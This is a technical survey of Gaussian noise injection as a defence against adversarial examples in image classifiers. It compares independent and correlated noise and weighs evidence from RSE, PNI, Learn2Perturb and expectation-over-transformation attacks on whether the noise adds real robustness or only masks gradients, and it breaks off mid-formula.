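# Gaussian noise as a defence against adversarial examples: why independent noise fails against tailored attacks, and the move to correlated noise

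## Adversarial examples, injected noise, and independent versus correlated noise

Gaussian noise injection is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. The defender adds random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the network's input or internal values. Most of these defences draw the noise for each value independently. Some later ones draw it jointly, so that the noise added to one value tends to move with the noise added to certain others. Researchers dispute how much protection either kind gives, partly because a defence can stop an attacker's tools from working without making the network harder to fool.

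NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples back at least to 2004, when researchers found them for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could easily manipulate image-recognition networks too, and coined the term "adversarial example". A person looking at the altered picture still recognises the original object and often notices no change. Many defences followed, but NIST notes a history of researchers testing defences against weak attackers, then stronger attacks breaking them.

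*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple algebra to show why such a small change does so much damage. A unit in the network multiplies each of n input values by a weight (a number the network has learned) and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The change in the total therefore grows with n, while the change to each value stays at ε. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the total then typically moves by about εm√n, which is about 55 times less for a CIFAR-10 image. A network can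 therefore tolerate random noise and still fail on an adversarial change of the same size.

### Attacks, budgets and scores

A claim of robustness means little without a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls that description a threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers usually aim for any wrong answer, though some want a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious file.

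The attacker's capabilities are defined by the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance over all the values. Budgets under the two norms are not directly comparable. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which benchmarks also use, is much tighter than it sounds.

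A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker either has only its outputs or builds a substitute model, attacks that, and hopes the attack also works on the real target. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender should always assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle they take from cryptography. The defender may still keep each fresh draw of noise secret, provided the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. This exception does not cover a fixed random vector added to every output, because the attacker could work it out by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

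The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which rises as the network's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

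For a linear model that single step is the best possible one. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a long step can end up somewhere useless. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their evidence comes from networks without randomness. If a network draws new noise at every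 pass, the gradient changes each time, so a PGD step follows a partly random direction unless the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. It is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack could lower it. It should be reported with clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 defended models, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

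Those models come from the public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2020), whose rules excluded any network with randomness in its forward pass, the computation that turns an input into a prediction. Such a network may classify the same image differently on two runs, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. The exclusion left noise defences without a common ranking, and most of their published scores come from individual papers, each with its own choice of attack.

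The best-established defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem within a problem:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the perturbation δ, within the attacker's budget, that does the most harm, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average loss low under such perturbations. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the results. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained with FGSM, which is faster, and cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Many noise defences also include adversarial training, so we can learn little about the noise from a high combined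 score without comparing it with the score for adversarial training alone.

### Where the noise goes, and when

A defender can add noise to the input, to the activations (the values that pass from one layer to the next) or to the weights. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) considers all three. In the experiments of *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), noise in the layers protected better than noise in the weights.

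When the noise is added matters at least as much. If the defender adds it only during training, the finished network is an ordinary deterministic one that has learned from noisy data. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel and another with a uniform random amount between those limits. Their error rates on FGSM images were 86.2% and 90.4%, hardly different from the 89.4% of a network trained without noise. They argue that noise with zero mean and zero covariance has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, including the one the attacker will choose, so most noisy images are no harder to classify than clean ones. The noise was not Gaussian and the test covered one type of network on an easy dataset, but the argument depends only on the noise being independent.

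If the defender also adds noise at prediction time, the network becomes stochastic. It draws fresh random noise for each prediction, so a single output can't settle whether an attack has worked. In *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021) measure the attacker's gain as the highest probability of misclassification that any perturbation within the budget can produce, minus the probability of misclassification on the clean image.

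### Identity, diagonal and full covariance

The covariance matrix Σ determines the distribution of zero-mean Gaussian noise. Its diagonal entries are the variances, which set how widely each value spreads, and its off-diagonal entries are the covariances, which set how much two values vary together.

With identity covariance, Σ = σ²I, the noise values are independent and have the same variance, so the single number σ describes the whole distribution. A diagonal covariance lets the variances differ, so that some pixels or activations receive more noise than others, but the values remain independent. A full covariance also allows non-zero entries off the diagonal, which make the values correlated. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a diagonal matrix has 3,072 numbers to choose, and a full one has about 4.7 million. Defenders who want correlated noise therefore tend to add it in a small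 layer or restrict the form of the matrix.

Two features are enough to show what correlation does. Let the noise values be z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1. To sample them, draw two independent standard Gaussian numbers, u₁ and u₂. For a correlation of 0, use them as they are. For a correlation of 0.9, set z₁ = u₁ and z₂ = 0.9u₁ + 0.436u₂. The second value now mostly copies the first, and its variance is still 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. Anyone who looked at either feature alone would see exactly the same bell curve in both cases. The pairs are another matter:

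| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability density at (1, 1) | 0.059 | 0.216 |
| Probability density at (1, −1) | 0.059 | 0.000017 |
| Chance that z₁ and z₂ have opposite signs | 50% | 14% |
| Variance of the sum, z₁ + z₂ | 2 | 3.8 |
| Variance of the difference, z₁ − z₂ | 2 | 0.2 |

Without correlation, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally likely, and a plot of many draws forms a round cloud. With a correlation of 0.9, (1, 1) is about 13,000 times as likely as (1, −1), and the cloud becomes a narrow ellipse along the diagonal where the two values are equal. The total variance is 2 in both cases, but correlation moves some of it from the direction perpendicular to the diagonal to the direction along it.

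That shift can matter because a classifier responds to combinations of features. If its output depends on a weighted sum of features with weights w, the noise in that sum has variance wᵀΣw. Compared with independent noise, the correlated noise in the example produces almost twice the variance in a network that relies on the sum of the two features, and a tenth of the variance in one that relies on their difference. Unequal variances without correlation can also stretch the cloud, but only along the axes, one feature at a time, so stretching it along a combination of features requires covariances.

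A fair comparison has to hold the amount of noise fixed, since stronger noise of any shape affects both robust and clean accuracy. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise to the activations of a small image classifier and scaled their identity, diagonal and full covariance matrices to the same average variance per dimension.

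### A tangle of names

The literature has no settled terms for independent and correlated noise. "Univariate" noise means one independent draw per dimension, although the whole noise vector is multivariate. *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) uses the signal-processing terms "white" for independent noise and "coloured" for correlated noise.

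"Isotropic" is the most confusing term. Strictly, it means equal variance in all directions, which only identity-covariance noise has. Eustratiadis and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, apply it to any Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix and reserve "anisotropic" for correlated noise. Papers on certified robustness, which aims to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction, use the word differently. *ANCER* (2021) and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) both use diagonal matrices with unequal variances and call the noise anisotropic, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) follows that usage. Independent noise with variances of 1 and 4 is therefore isotropic in the 2021 Eustratiadis paper but anisotropic in these three. The Edinburgh group behind that 2021 paper also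 changed its own usage. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) uses "isotropic" for noise with a single learned strength and "parameter-wise" for noise with a separate strength for each parameter.

A result in favour of "anisotropic" noise may support correlated noise, or it may show only that some features should get more noise than others. Stating whether the covariance is identity, diagonal or full avoids this ambiguity.

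### Fewer adversarial examples, or better hidden ones?

Mądry and colleagues say the defender aims to build a model so that it has no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". The second aim gives much weaker security, because a later attacker may have a better way of finding the examples that still exist. Gradient masking makes a model appear robust because its gradients are a poor guide to the adversarial examples that remain. Carlini and colleagues warn that it can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the space of adversarial perturbations. There is good reason to suspect that noise added at prediction time masks gradients, since it randomises the gradients that PGD follows.

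The noise at prediction time may also do neither job. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares three randomised defences, one of which adds Gaussian noise to the input, with deterministic versions of the same defences. Under PGD the deterministic versions were about as robust as the originals, so the fresh randomness was not what protected those models. Noise during training could still help, and the comparison does not cover noise inside the network.

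The probability measure in the 2021 paper by Eustratiadis and colleagues makes the dispute precise. For a given image, some perturbation within the budget gives the attacker the highest chance of success. The dispute is over whether the noise lowers that chance or only makes the perturbation harder to find.

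## The case that independent noise makes networks more robust

The researchers who built noise defences between 2017 and 2021 argued that noise lowers the attacker's best chance of success. They said that training with noise regularises a network, keeping the weights from fitting the training images too closely and the output from changing sharply near each image. Averaging predictions over many noise draws imitates a large ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer. Fresh noise at each prediction also means that the attacker faces a slightly different network each time.

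If regularisation and voting work, they help even against an attacker who knows everything about the noise distribution, whereas a changing target only makes the attack harder to carry out. The defenders originally published the scores below, often against short attacks. Stronger attacks later lowered some of them.

### Training on noisy images

The simplest method uses noise only during training. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, made ten noisy copies of every training image and called the method Gaussian data augmentation. On pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The training problem is:

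min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Adversarial training looks for the worst δ within a budget, whereas this method averages over random ones. Zantedeschi and colleagues saw the averaging as an advantage. They argued that adversarial training usually strengthens the model in one direction per image and can leave the loss sharper in all the others, while Gaussian noise covers many directions with little computation. They also thought the bell curve mattered, because training with it makes the model's confidence fall gradually as an input moves away from a training example. On two toy datasets of points in a plane, Gaussian noise produced smoother confidence contours than uniform noise or adversarial examples.

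This picture may not carry over to images. In a plane, some noisy copies land close to the original point and others far away. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05, almost every copy lands at an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8, before any clipping. The model therefore receives very few inputs from the region in between, where the attacker works.

Noise training still flattened the loss around the MNIST test images, reducing the average size of the loss gradient from 0.061 to 0.024. Zantedeschi and colleagues also ran a white-box FGSM attack that enlarged the perturbation until the prediction changed. On average, the perturbation had to reach 44% of the image's norm, compared with 20% for the undefended network. The CIFAR-10 results were weaker. When the attack images came from a different network, noise training raised accuracy under FGSM from 51.6% to 60.0%, but under three more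 elaborate attacks the noise-trained network scored 0.4 to 1.2 points below the undefended one.

The finished network is deterministic, so the attacker has no noise to average out, and random gradients can't explain the gains. But a flat loss can still make a one-step attack fail, and the white-box tests relied on FGSM and close variants.

### Voting over many noise draws

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) kept the noise on at prediction time in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*. Their method, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), adds independent Gaussian noise to the input of every convolution layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image). They set the noise strengths by hand, typically σ = 0.2 before the first convolution layer and 0.1 before the others. To classify an image, the defender runs the network several times, with new noise on each run, adds up the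 class probabilities and picks the class with the highest total.

An ordinary ensemble needs a separate set of weights for each member, whereas RSE produces an unlimited number of slightly different networks from one set, since each noise draw defines another. In practice, accuracy levelled off after about ten draws, although the main experiments used 50.

An ensemble of noisy predictions works only if the individual predictions are accurate enough, however, and Liu and colleagues show why training with noise makes them so. Suppose two noise draws assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their individual losses, measured as −log(probability), average 1.20. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. By Jensen's inequality, the ensemble's loss can never exceed the average of the individual losses. Training lowers that average, and so lowers an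 upper bound on the ensemble's loss.

This argument explains why the ensemble classifies clean images well. For robustness, Liu and colleagues offer a second derivation. When the noise is small, the average loss is approximately:

E[ L(noisy network) ] ≈ L(noise-free network) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise, and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The first-order term disappears because the noise averages to zero. The second-order term remains and penalizes curvature, and this penalty grows with the variance of the noise. Liu and colleagues equate this penalty with the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the loss can change as the input moves. A small constant would make the network robust, since no small perturbation could then raise the loss by much.

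The derivation is suggestive but not conclusive. It assumes a convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have. Low curvature also limits how fast the gradient changes, not how large it is. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature, yet an attacker can still increase it with a small change to the input.

Liu and colleagues tested RSE on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a 16-layer network, under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack. C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the network. It minimises the squared size of the change plus c times a term that falls as the attack succeeds, so a larger c allows more distortion. At c = 0.03, RSE kept 86.1% accuracy, followed by Gaussian data augmentation with capped activations at 47.9%, while the undefended network kept 8.9%. At c = 0.2, RSE's accuracy fell to 34.8%. PGD-based adversarial training did slightly better than RSE but took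 about ten times as long to train.

The attacker in these tests knew about the randomness. Liu and colleagues adapted the C&W objective to it with a method designed for attacking ensembles, a more serious attempt than many later papers made. They also openly state that one purpose of the noise at prediction time is "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks".

This aim is in tension with the voting argument, because averaging more draws makes the prediction more stable, which gives the attacker a fixed target again. Consistent with this, voting over 50 draws added about eight points of accuracy under weaker attacks but did worse than a single draw under very strong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the noisy networks misclassify a strongly perturbed input, so the majority vote is wrong, while a single network may occasionally be right by chance.

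They also found that adding noise only at prediction time cut clean accuracy to about 20%, so the network has to be trained with the noise too. Even then, noise does not always help. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports that when the attacker estimated gradients by sampling, networks with Gaussian noise on their weights or activations did worse than the undefended network at most attack strengths.

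### Letting training set the strength

In RSE, someone has to set σ by hand. He, Rakin and Fan developed *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI) to learn σ during training instead. They also thought that earlier noise defences, including RSE, scored well mainly because their gradients were random, and they wanted PNI to actually regularise the network.

For each input, activation or weight v that receives noise in layer l, the network uses:

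v′ = v + αₗ · η, with η drawn from N(0, σₗ²)

Here σₗ is the standard deviation of the layer's values before noise is added, and αₗ sets the noise's standard deviation as a fraction of σₗ. α starts at 0.25, so if a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise initially has a standard deviation of 0.0125. The network draws a new η for every value at every prediction. Each layer has a single α, which training adjusts by gradient descent along with the weights. This adds 20 parameters to the roughly 270,000 in ResNet-20, the 20-layer network used in most of the experiments.

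The method fails with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, every α in ResNet-20 shrank to below 0.01, and the network scored 92.1% on clean images but 0% under PGD. The curvature formula above shows that noise raises the average loss roughly in proportion to α² if the loss curves upwards around the current weights. Gradient descent can remove this increase by turning the noise off, and nothing in the training objective favours keeping it on.

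He, Rakin and Fan therefore added adversarial training. Their loss gives equal weight to clean images and to adversarial ones made with PGD:

L_total = 0.5 · L(clean image) + 0.5 · L(adversarial image)

They expected α to settle at a moderate value, since too much noise would reduce accuracy on both clean and adversarial images and too little would not regularise the network. With noise on the weights, ResNet-20 reached 84.9% on clean images and 45.9% under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 83.8% and 39.1% for adversarial training alone. Noise on the input or the activations helped less, giving 43% to 44% under PGD. Nearly all the learned noise was in the first five layers, where α ranged from 0.05 to 0.77, while in the other fifteen it was at most 0.033.

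The noise also had to be on while PGD made the training images. When He, Rakin and Fan turned it off for that step, α stayed near zero in every layer but one, where it grew to 5.9, and accuracy under PGD was only 18.1%. They treat this as a practical requirement of the method. But gradient descent may keep α large because more noise makes PGD's training images less harmful and so lowers the training loss, whether or not it makes the network more robust.

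The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for seven network sizes, with PNI on the weights. PGD takes seven steps at ε = 8/255, and "2×" means twice as many channels per layer.

| Network | Clean, adversarial training only | Clean, with PNI | PGD, adversarial training only | PGD, with PNI | PGD, PNI-trained but noise off at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 83.8% | 84.9% | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
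| ResNet-32 | 85.6% | 85.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 86.5% | 86.8% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20 (1.5×) | 85.8% | 86.0% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20 (2×) | 86.3% | 86.2% | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20 (4×) | 87.5% | 87.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

PNI scored higher than adversarial training alone under PGD on all seven networks. With the noise switched off after training (last column), six of the seven became less robust than networks that had never had noise, while their accuracy on clean images held steady or rose slightly. This is harder for the defenders to explain, because regularisation shapes the weights during training, so much of its benefit should remain without the noise.

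### Did the noise regularise the network?

He, Rakin and Fan saw this problem and gave several replies. In the most original, they argued that a defence that only scrambles the attacker's gradients should gain accuracy under attack but lose accuracy on clean images, whereas one that regularises the network should make the same gain without that loss. PNI raised accuracy under attack by 6.8 points and clean accuracy by 1.1 points on ResNet-20, so they concluded that it regularises.

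The argument has some force, since a network that merely became noisier should classify clean images worse. But five of the seven changes in clean accuracy lie between −0.1 and 0.3 points, and on ResNet-44 clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. PNI's loss also gives half its weight to clean images, which would itself favour clean accuracy unless the baseline used the same loss. More importantly, both explanations could be true, since noise could regularise a network slightly while greatly misleading the attacker.

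Their second reply was to test PNI against a published five-point checklist for gradient masking, and it passed every item. For instance, a one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, and an attacker with an unlimited budget should always succeed. They also attacked an 18-layer network with up to 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed above that of adversarial training alone. They reasoned that if the protection came from random gradients, enough steps should eventually have broken it.

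However, taking more steps does not replace averaging over noise draws, because each PGD step keeps only the sign of the gradient. Suppose raising one pixel value changes the loss at a rate of +10 under one noise draw in five and −1 under the other four. The average rate is +1.2, so the attacker should raise the value. But an attacker who uses one draw per step will lower it in four steps out of five, however many steps the attack takes.

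*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a related defence that combined adversarial training with weights drawn from learned Gaussian distributions. It raised a VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.1% to 45.4% under a PGD attack at ε = 0.035 that used new weights at each step but did not average gradients within a step. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, steps beyond the 150th did not help the attacker, but *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) found that averaging the gradient at each step removed the defence's advantage. Accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, compared with 30.6% for adversarial training alone.

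PNI's black-box results are also open to dispute. An attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different inputs, fooled an adversarially trained 18-layer network on close to 80% of images, and on 58% once the weights had PNI noise. But noisy outputs also spoil these estimates. A transfer test avoids this problem because the attacker prepares the images on another network. Images made on the adversarially trained network left the PNI network with 75.1% accuracy, and images made on the PNI network left the adversarially trained network with 75.2%. He, Rakin and Fan inferred that the noise hardly weakens PGD. The nearly equal scores suggest that PGD can find useful directions through the noise, though the attack was mild, since about three in four images were still classified correctly.

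### Keeping the noise from fading

In PNI, only adversarial training pushes α away from zero. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) found that the noise in PNI still drifted towards zero as training went on. Its own method gives each element of a layer's output a separate noise strength, θ, so that a feature that tolerates noise well can receive more than its neighbour. The draws remain independent, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix.

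The weights and the noise strengths pull against each other, since the weights are easier to train when θ is small. Learn2Perturb updates them in alternation:

1. With the noise strengths fixed, it updates the weights to reduce the classification loss under noise.
2. With the weights fixed, it updates the noise strengths to reduce the same loss plus a term proportional to −√θ/τ.

The added term rewards larger noise. Its effect is strongest when θ is close to zero, because the square root is steepest there, and it weakens as τ grows during training. A minimum value for θ also keeps the noise from vanishing. Training updates only the weights for the first 20 passes through the data, and the method uses PGD adversarial training throughout.

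Under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, Learn2Perturb reached 51.1% accuracy on ResNet-20 and 56.1% on a much larger 18-layer ResNet. PNI reached 45.9% and 49.4% on the same networks. Jeddi and colleagues also ran a test missing from the PNI paper, averaging the gradient over 80 noise draws at each step. Learn2Perturb kept 53.3% accuracy, Adv-BNN 51.2% and PNI 48.7%. If those scores come from the 18-layer network, averaging lowered each method's accuracy by less than three points. This is proponents' best evidence that independent noise does more than randomise gradients, and it conflicts with Zimmermann's result for Adv-BNN. However, the two tests used different datasets and networks, and Zimmermann's attack ran for 150 steps, compared with seven in Learn2Perturb's standard PGD test.

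Learn2Perturb does less well than PNI if the test is whether clean accuracy rises. On the 18-layer network it scored 85.3% on clean images, compared with 85.5% for adversarial training alone and 87.2% for PNI. On ResNet-56 it was 1.7 points below adversarial training. If clean accuracy is a reason to trust PNI, it is also a reason to be more suspicious of Learn2Perturb, even though Learn2Perturb beat PNI.

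The C&W results give another reason for caution. The attack's confidence setting, κ, sets how far past the decision boundary the attacker pushes the image. At κ = 0, accuracy was 66.9% with PNI, 83.6% with Learn2Perturb and zero with adversarial training alone. At κ = 5, it fell to 0.8% with PNI and 34.8% with Learn2Perturb. An image that has only just crossed the boundary can easily fall back when the network draws new noise, so much of the protection at κ = 0 came from the attacker stopping too early. Some decline was inevitable, because C&W has no fixed budget and a higher κ permits larger changes, but PNI's decline was strikingly large.

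Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks*, rewarded noise more directly. In their method, SE-SNN, a layer computes both a mean and a standard deviation for each of its neurons from the previous layer's output, then draws each neuron's value independently. The amount of noise therefore depends on the image. Training adds a penalty for each neuron:

max(0, b − log σ)

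The entropy of a Gaussian, a measure of its unpredictability, rises with log σ, so the penalty favours unpredictable neurons until log σ reaches the threshold b. The classification loss favours less noise wherever noise would cause mistakes. Yu and colleagues describe the result as learned data augmentation applied to the network's internal features instead of its input images.

Yu and colleagues tested SE-SNN's robustness only on MNIST, using a small network of three fully connected layers with noise in the last. They attacked it with one-step FGSM, with ε up to 0.5, and with C&W, averaging the gradient over several noise draws for both attacks. SE-SNN was more robust than RSE and Adv-BNN. RSE did well under C&W but very badly under FGSM, even after they tried to retune its σ. They took this as evidence for learning the noise strength rather than setting it by hand.

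The entropy reward depends on the absolute size of the noise, so a network could increase it by scaling up both its means and its standard deviations, then shrinking the next layer's weights to compensate. The noise would be no stronger relative to the signal. PNI avoids this weakness by tying its noise to the spread of the values in each layer, so enlarging those values also enlarges the noise.

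## The case that independent noise only hides the gradient

Critics of noise defences think the noise mostly masks the gradient and leaves the adversarial examples in place. If they are right, an attacker who recovers a usable gradient should do about as well as against a network without noise.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made this case in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscating the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat models the defenders had chosen. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training.

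A defence can spoil a gradient in three ways. It can shatter the gradient by including a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. The attacker can get around this by using the real step in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass. A defence can also pass its output through a network repeatedly, which amounts to using one extremely deep network. The gradient is then a product of many factors, so it tends to explode or vanish. A defence can also draw random numbers at prediction time, which makes the gradient stochastic. Each gradient is correct for the network that produced it, but the next prediction will use a different draw.

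Gaussian noise only makes the gradients stochastic. Adding a random number to an activation leaves the network as smooth as before, so the attacker only has to handle the randomness and doesn't need a substitute for any part of the network.

### Averaging over the noise

The standard way to recover the gradient is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised for a different problem. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, they wanted physical objects that would fool a classifier from any angle, and 3D-printed a turtle that it labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also altered 1,000 flat images to withstand random rotation, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and added Gaussian noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of the random changes, so EOT worked against Gaussian noise from the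 start, at least in that mixture.

The method rests on one line of calculus. Let η be the noise, with density p(η), and let L(x, η) be the loss on image x under that noise. The attacker wants to raise the average loss:

J(x) = E[ L(x, η) ] = ∫ L(x, η) p(η) dη

The density p(η) doesn't depend on the image, so differentiating with respect to x affects only L:

∇J(x) = ∫ ∇ₓL(x, η) p(η) dη = E[ ∇ₓL(x, η) ]

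The gradient of the average over the noise is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by running the network m times with fresh noise and averaging the m gradients. The attacker then takes a PGD step and repeats the process. This requires knowing only the distribution of the noise, which the attacker already knows under the usual threat model.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value varies with the noise, following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. One draw gives the right sign about 58% of the time, because Φ(0.2) = 0.58, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Averaging m draws divides the standard deviation by √m, so the chance becomes Φ(0.2√m), which is 84% for 25 draws and 98% for 100.

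Even 58% is useful to an attacker. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image behaved this way and mattered equally, a step based on one draw would raise the loss 16% as much as a perfect step would. That is about nine times the typical effect of a random change of the same size.

In their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues used EOT against several randomised defences. EOT alone defeated random cropping and rescaling, but the attack also needed a smooth substitute for two image transformations that shatter the gradient as well. Stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each of many steps cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. EOT also reduced the accuracy of a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image from 32.8% to 0%, although its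 designers had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible".

The attackers tested both pruning and resizing and padding under a stricter criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs. Resizing and padding still failed on every image, and pruning kept less than 10% accuracy. This matters more than the headline scores because it shows that single perturbations worked under nearly every random draw, so the randomness had barely lowered the attacker's best chance of success.

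None of these defences adds Gaussian noise, but the calculus applies to it too. It guarantees that the attacker can find the direction that raises the average loss, but doesn't determine how far the loss will rise within the budget. The 2017 paper reports that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so randomness may still give some real protection.

### Small steps as a substitute for averaging

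In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated five published attacks with one noise draw per step instead of many, to see whether the attackers had needed EOT at all.

| Defence | Steps × draws, with averaging | Success | Steps, one draw each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
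| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector that tests images with Gaussian noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues broke resizing and pruning without averaging gradients, and their only other change was to use fewer steps against resizing. Random cropping required smaller steps, while discontinuous activations and the detector required smaller steps and more of them. No attack used more gradients in total than the original. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* acknowledges that discontinuous activations are not random. The original attackers had added the noise to estimate a gradient that the defence had shattered. That leaves four randomised defences as evidence, and only the detector uses Gaussian noise.

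An attack with many small steps averages the noise even without explicitly averaging gradients. If a pixel value's gradient has the right sign 58% of the time, as in the earlier example, then in 100 steps the attacker moves the value the right way about 58 times and the wrong way about 42 times, a net gain of 16 steps. Smaller steps make better use of this gain. With a budget of 8/255 and the same odds throughout, steps of 2/255 leave the value wandering, and its long-run average position is only 3.8/255 in the right direction. With steps of 0.5/255, the average is 6.7/255, close to the limit, but the value takes about 100 steps to get there.

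This weakens one argument for PNI, which relied on its accuracy levelling off after about 40 steps of PGD. If He, Rakin and Fan kept the step size fixed, random gradients would produce the same plateau, because the attack's objective would end up fluctuating around a long-run average that further steps don't improve.

But small steps fail when a few noise draws give large gradients in one direction and most give small gradients in the other, as in the earlier example of +10 and −1. The attacker then has to average the gradients before taking the sign.

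Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) put the comparison on a more general footing in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They treat the attack as stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of optimising with noisy gradients. On a smooth, convex problem, its error after T steps is of order

1/T + s/√T

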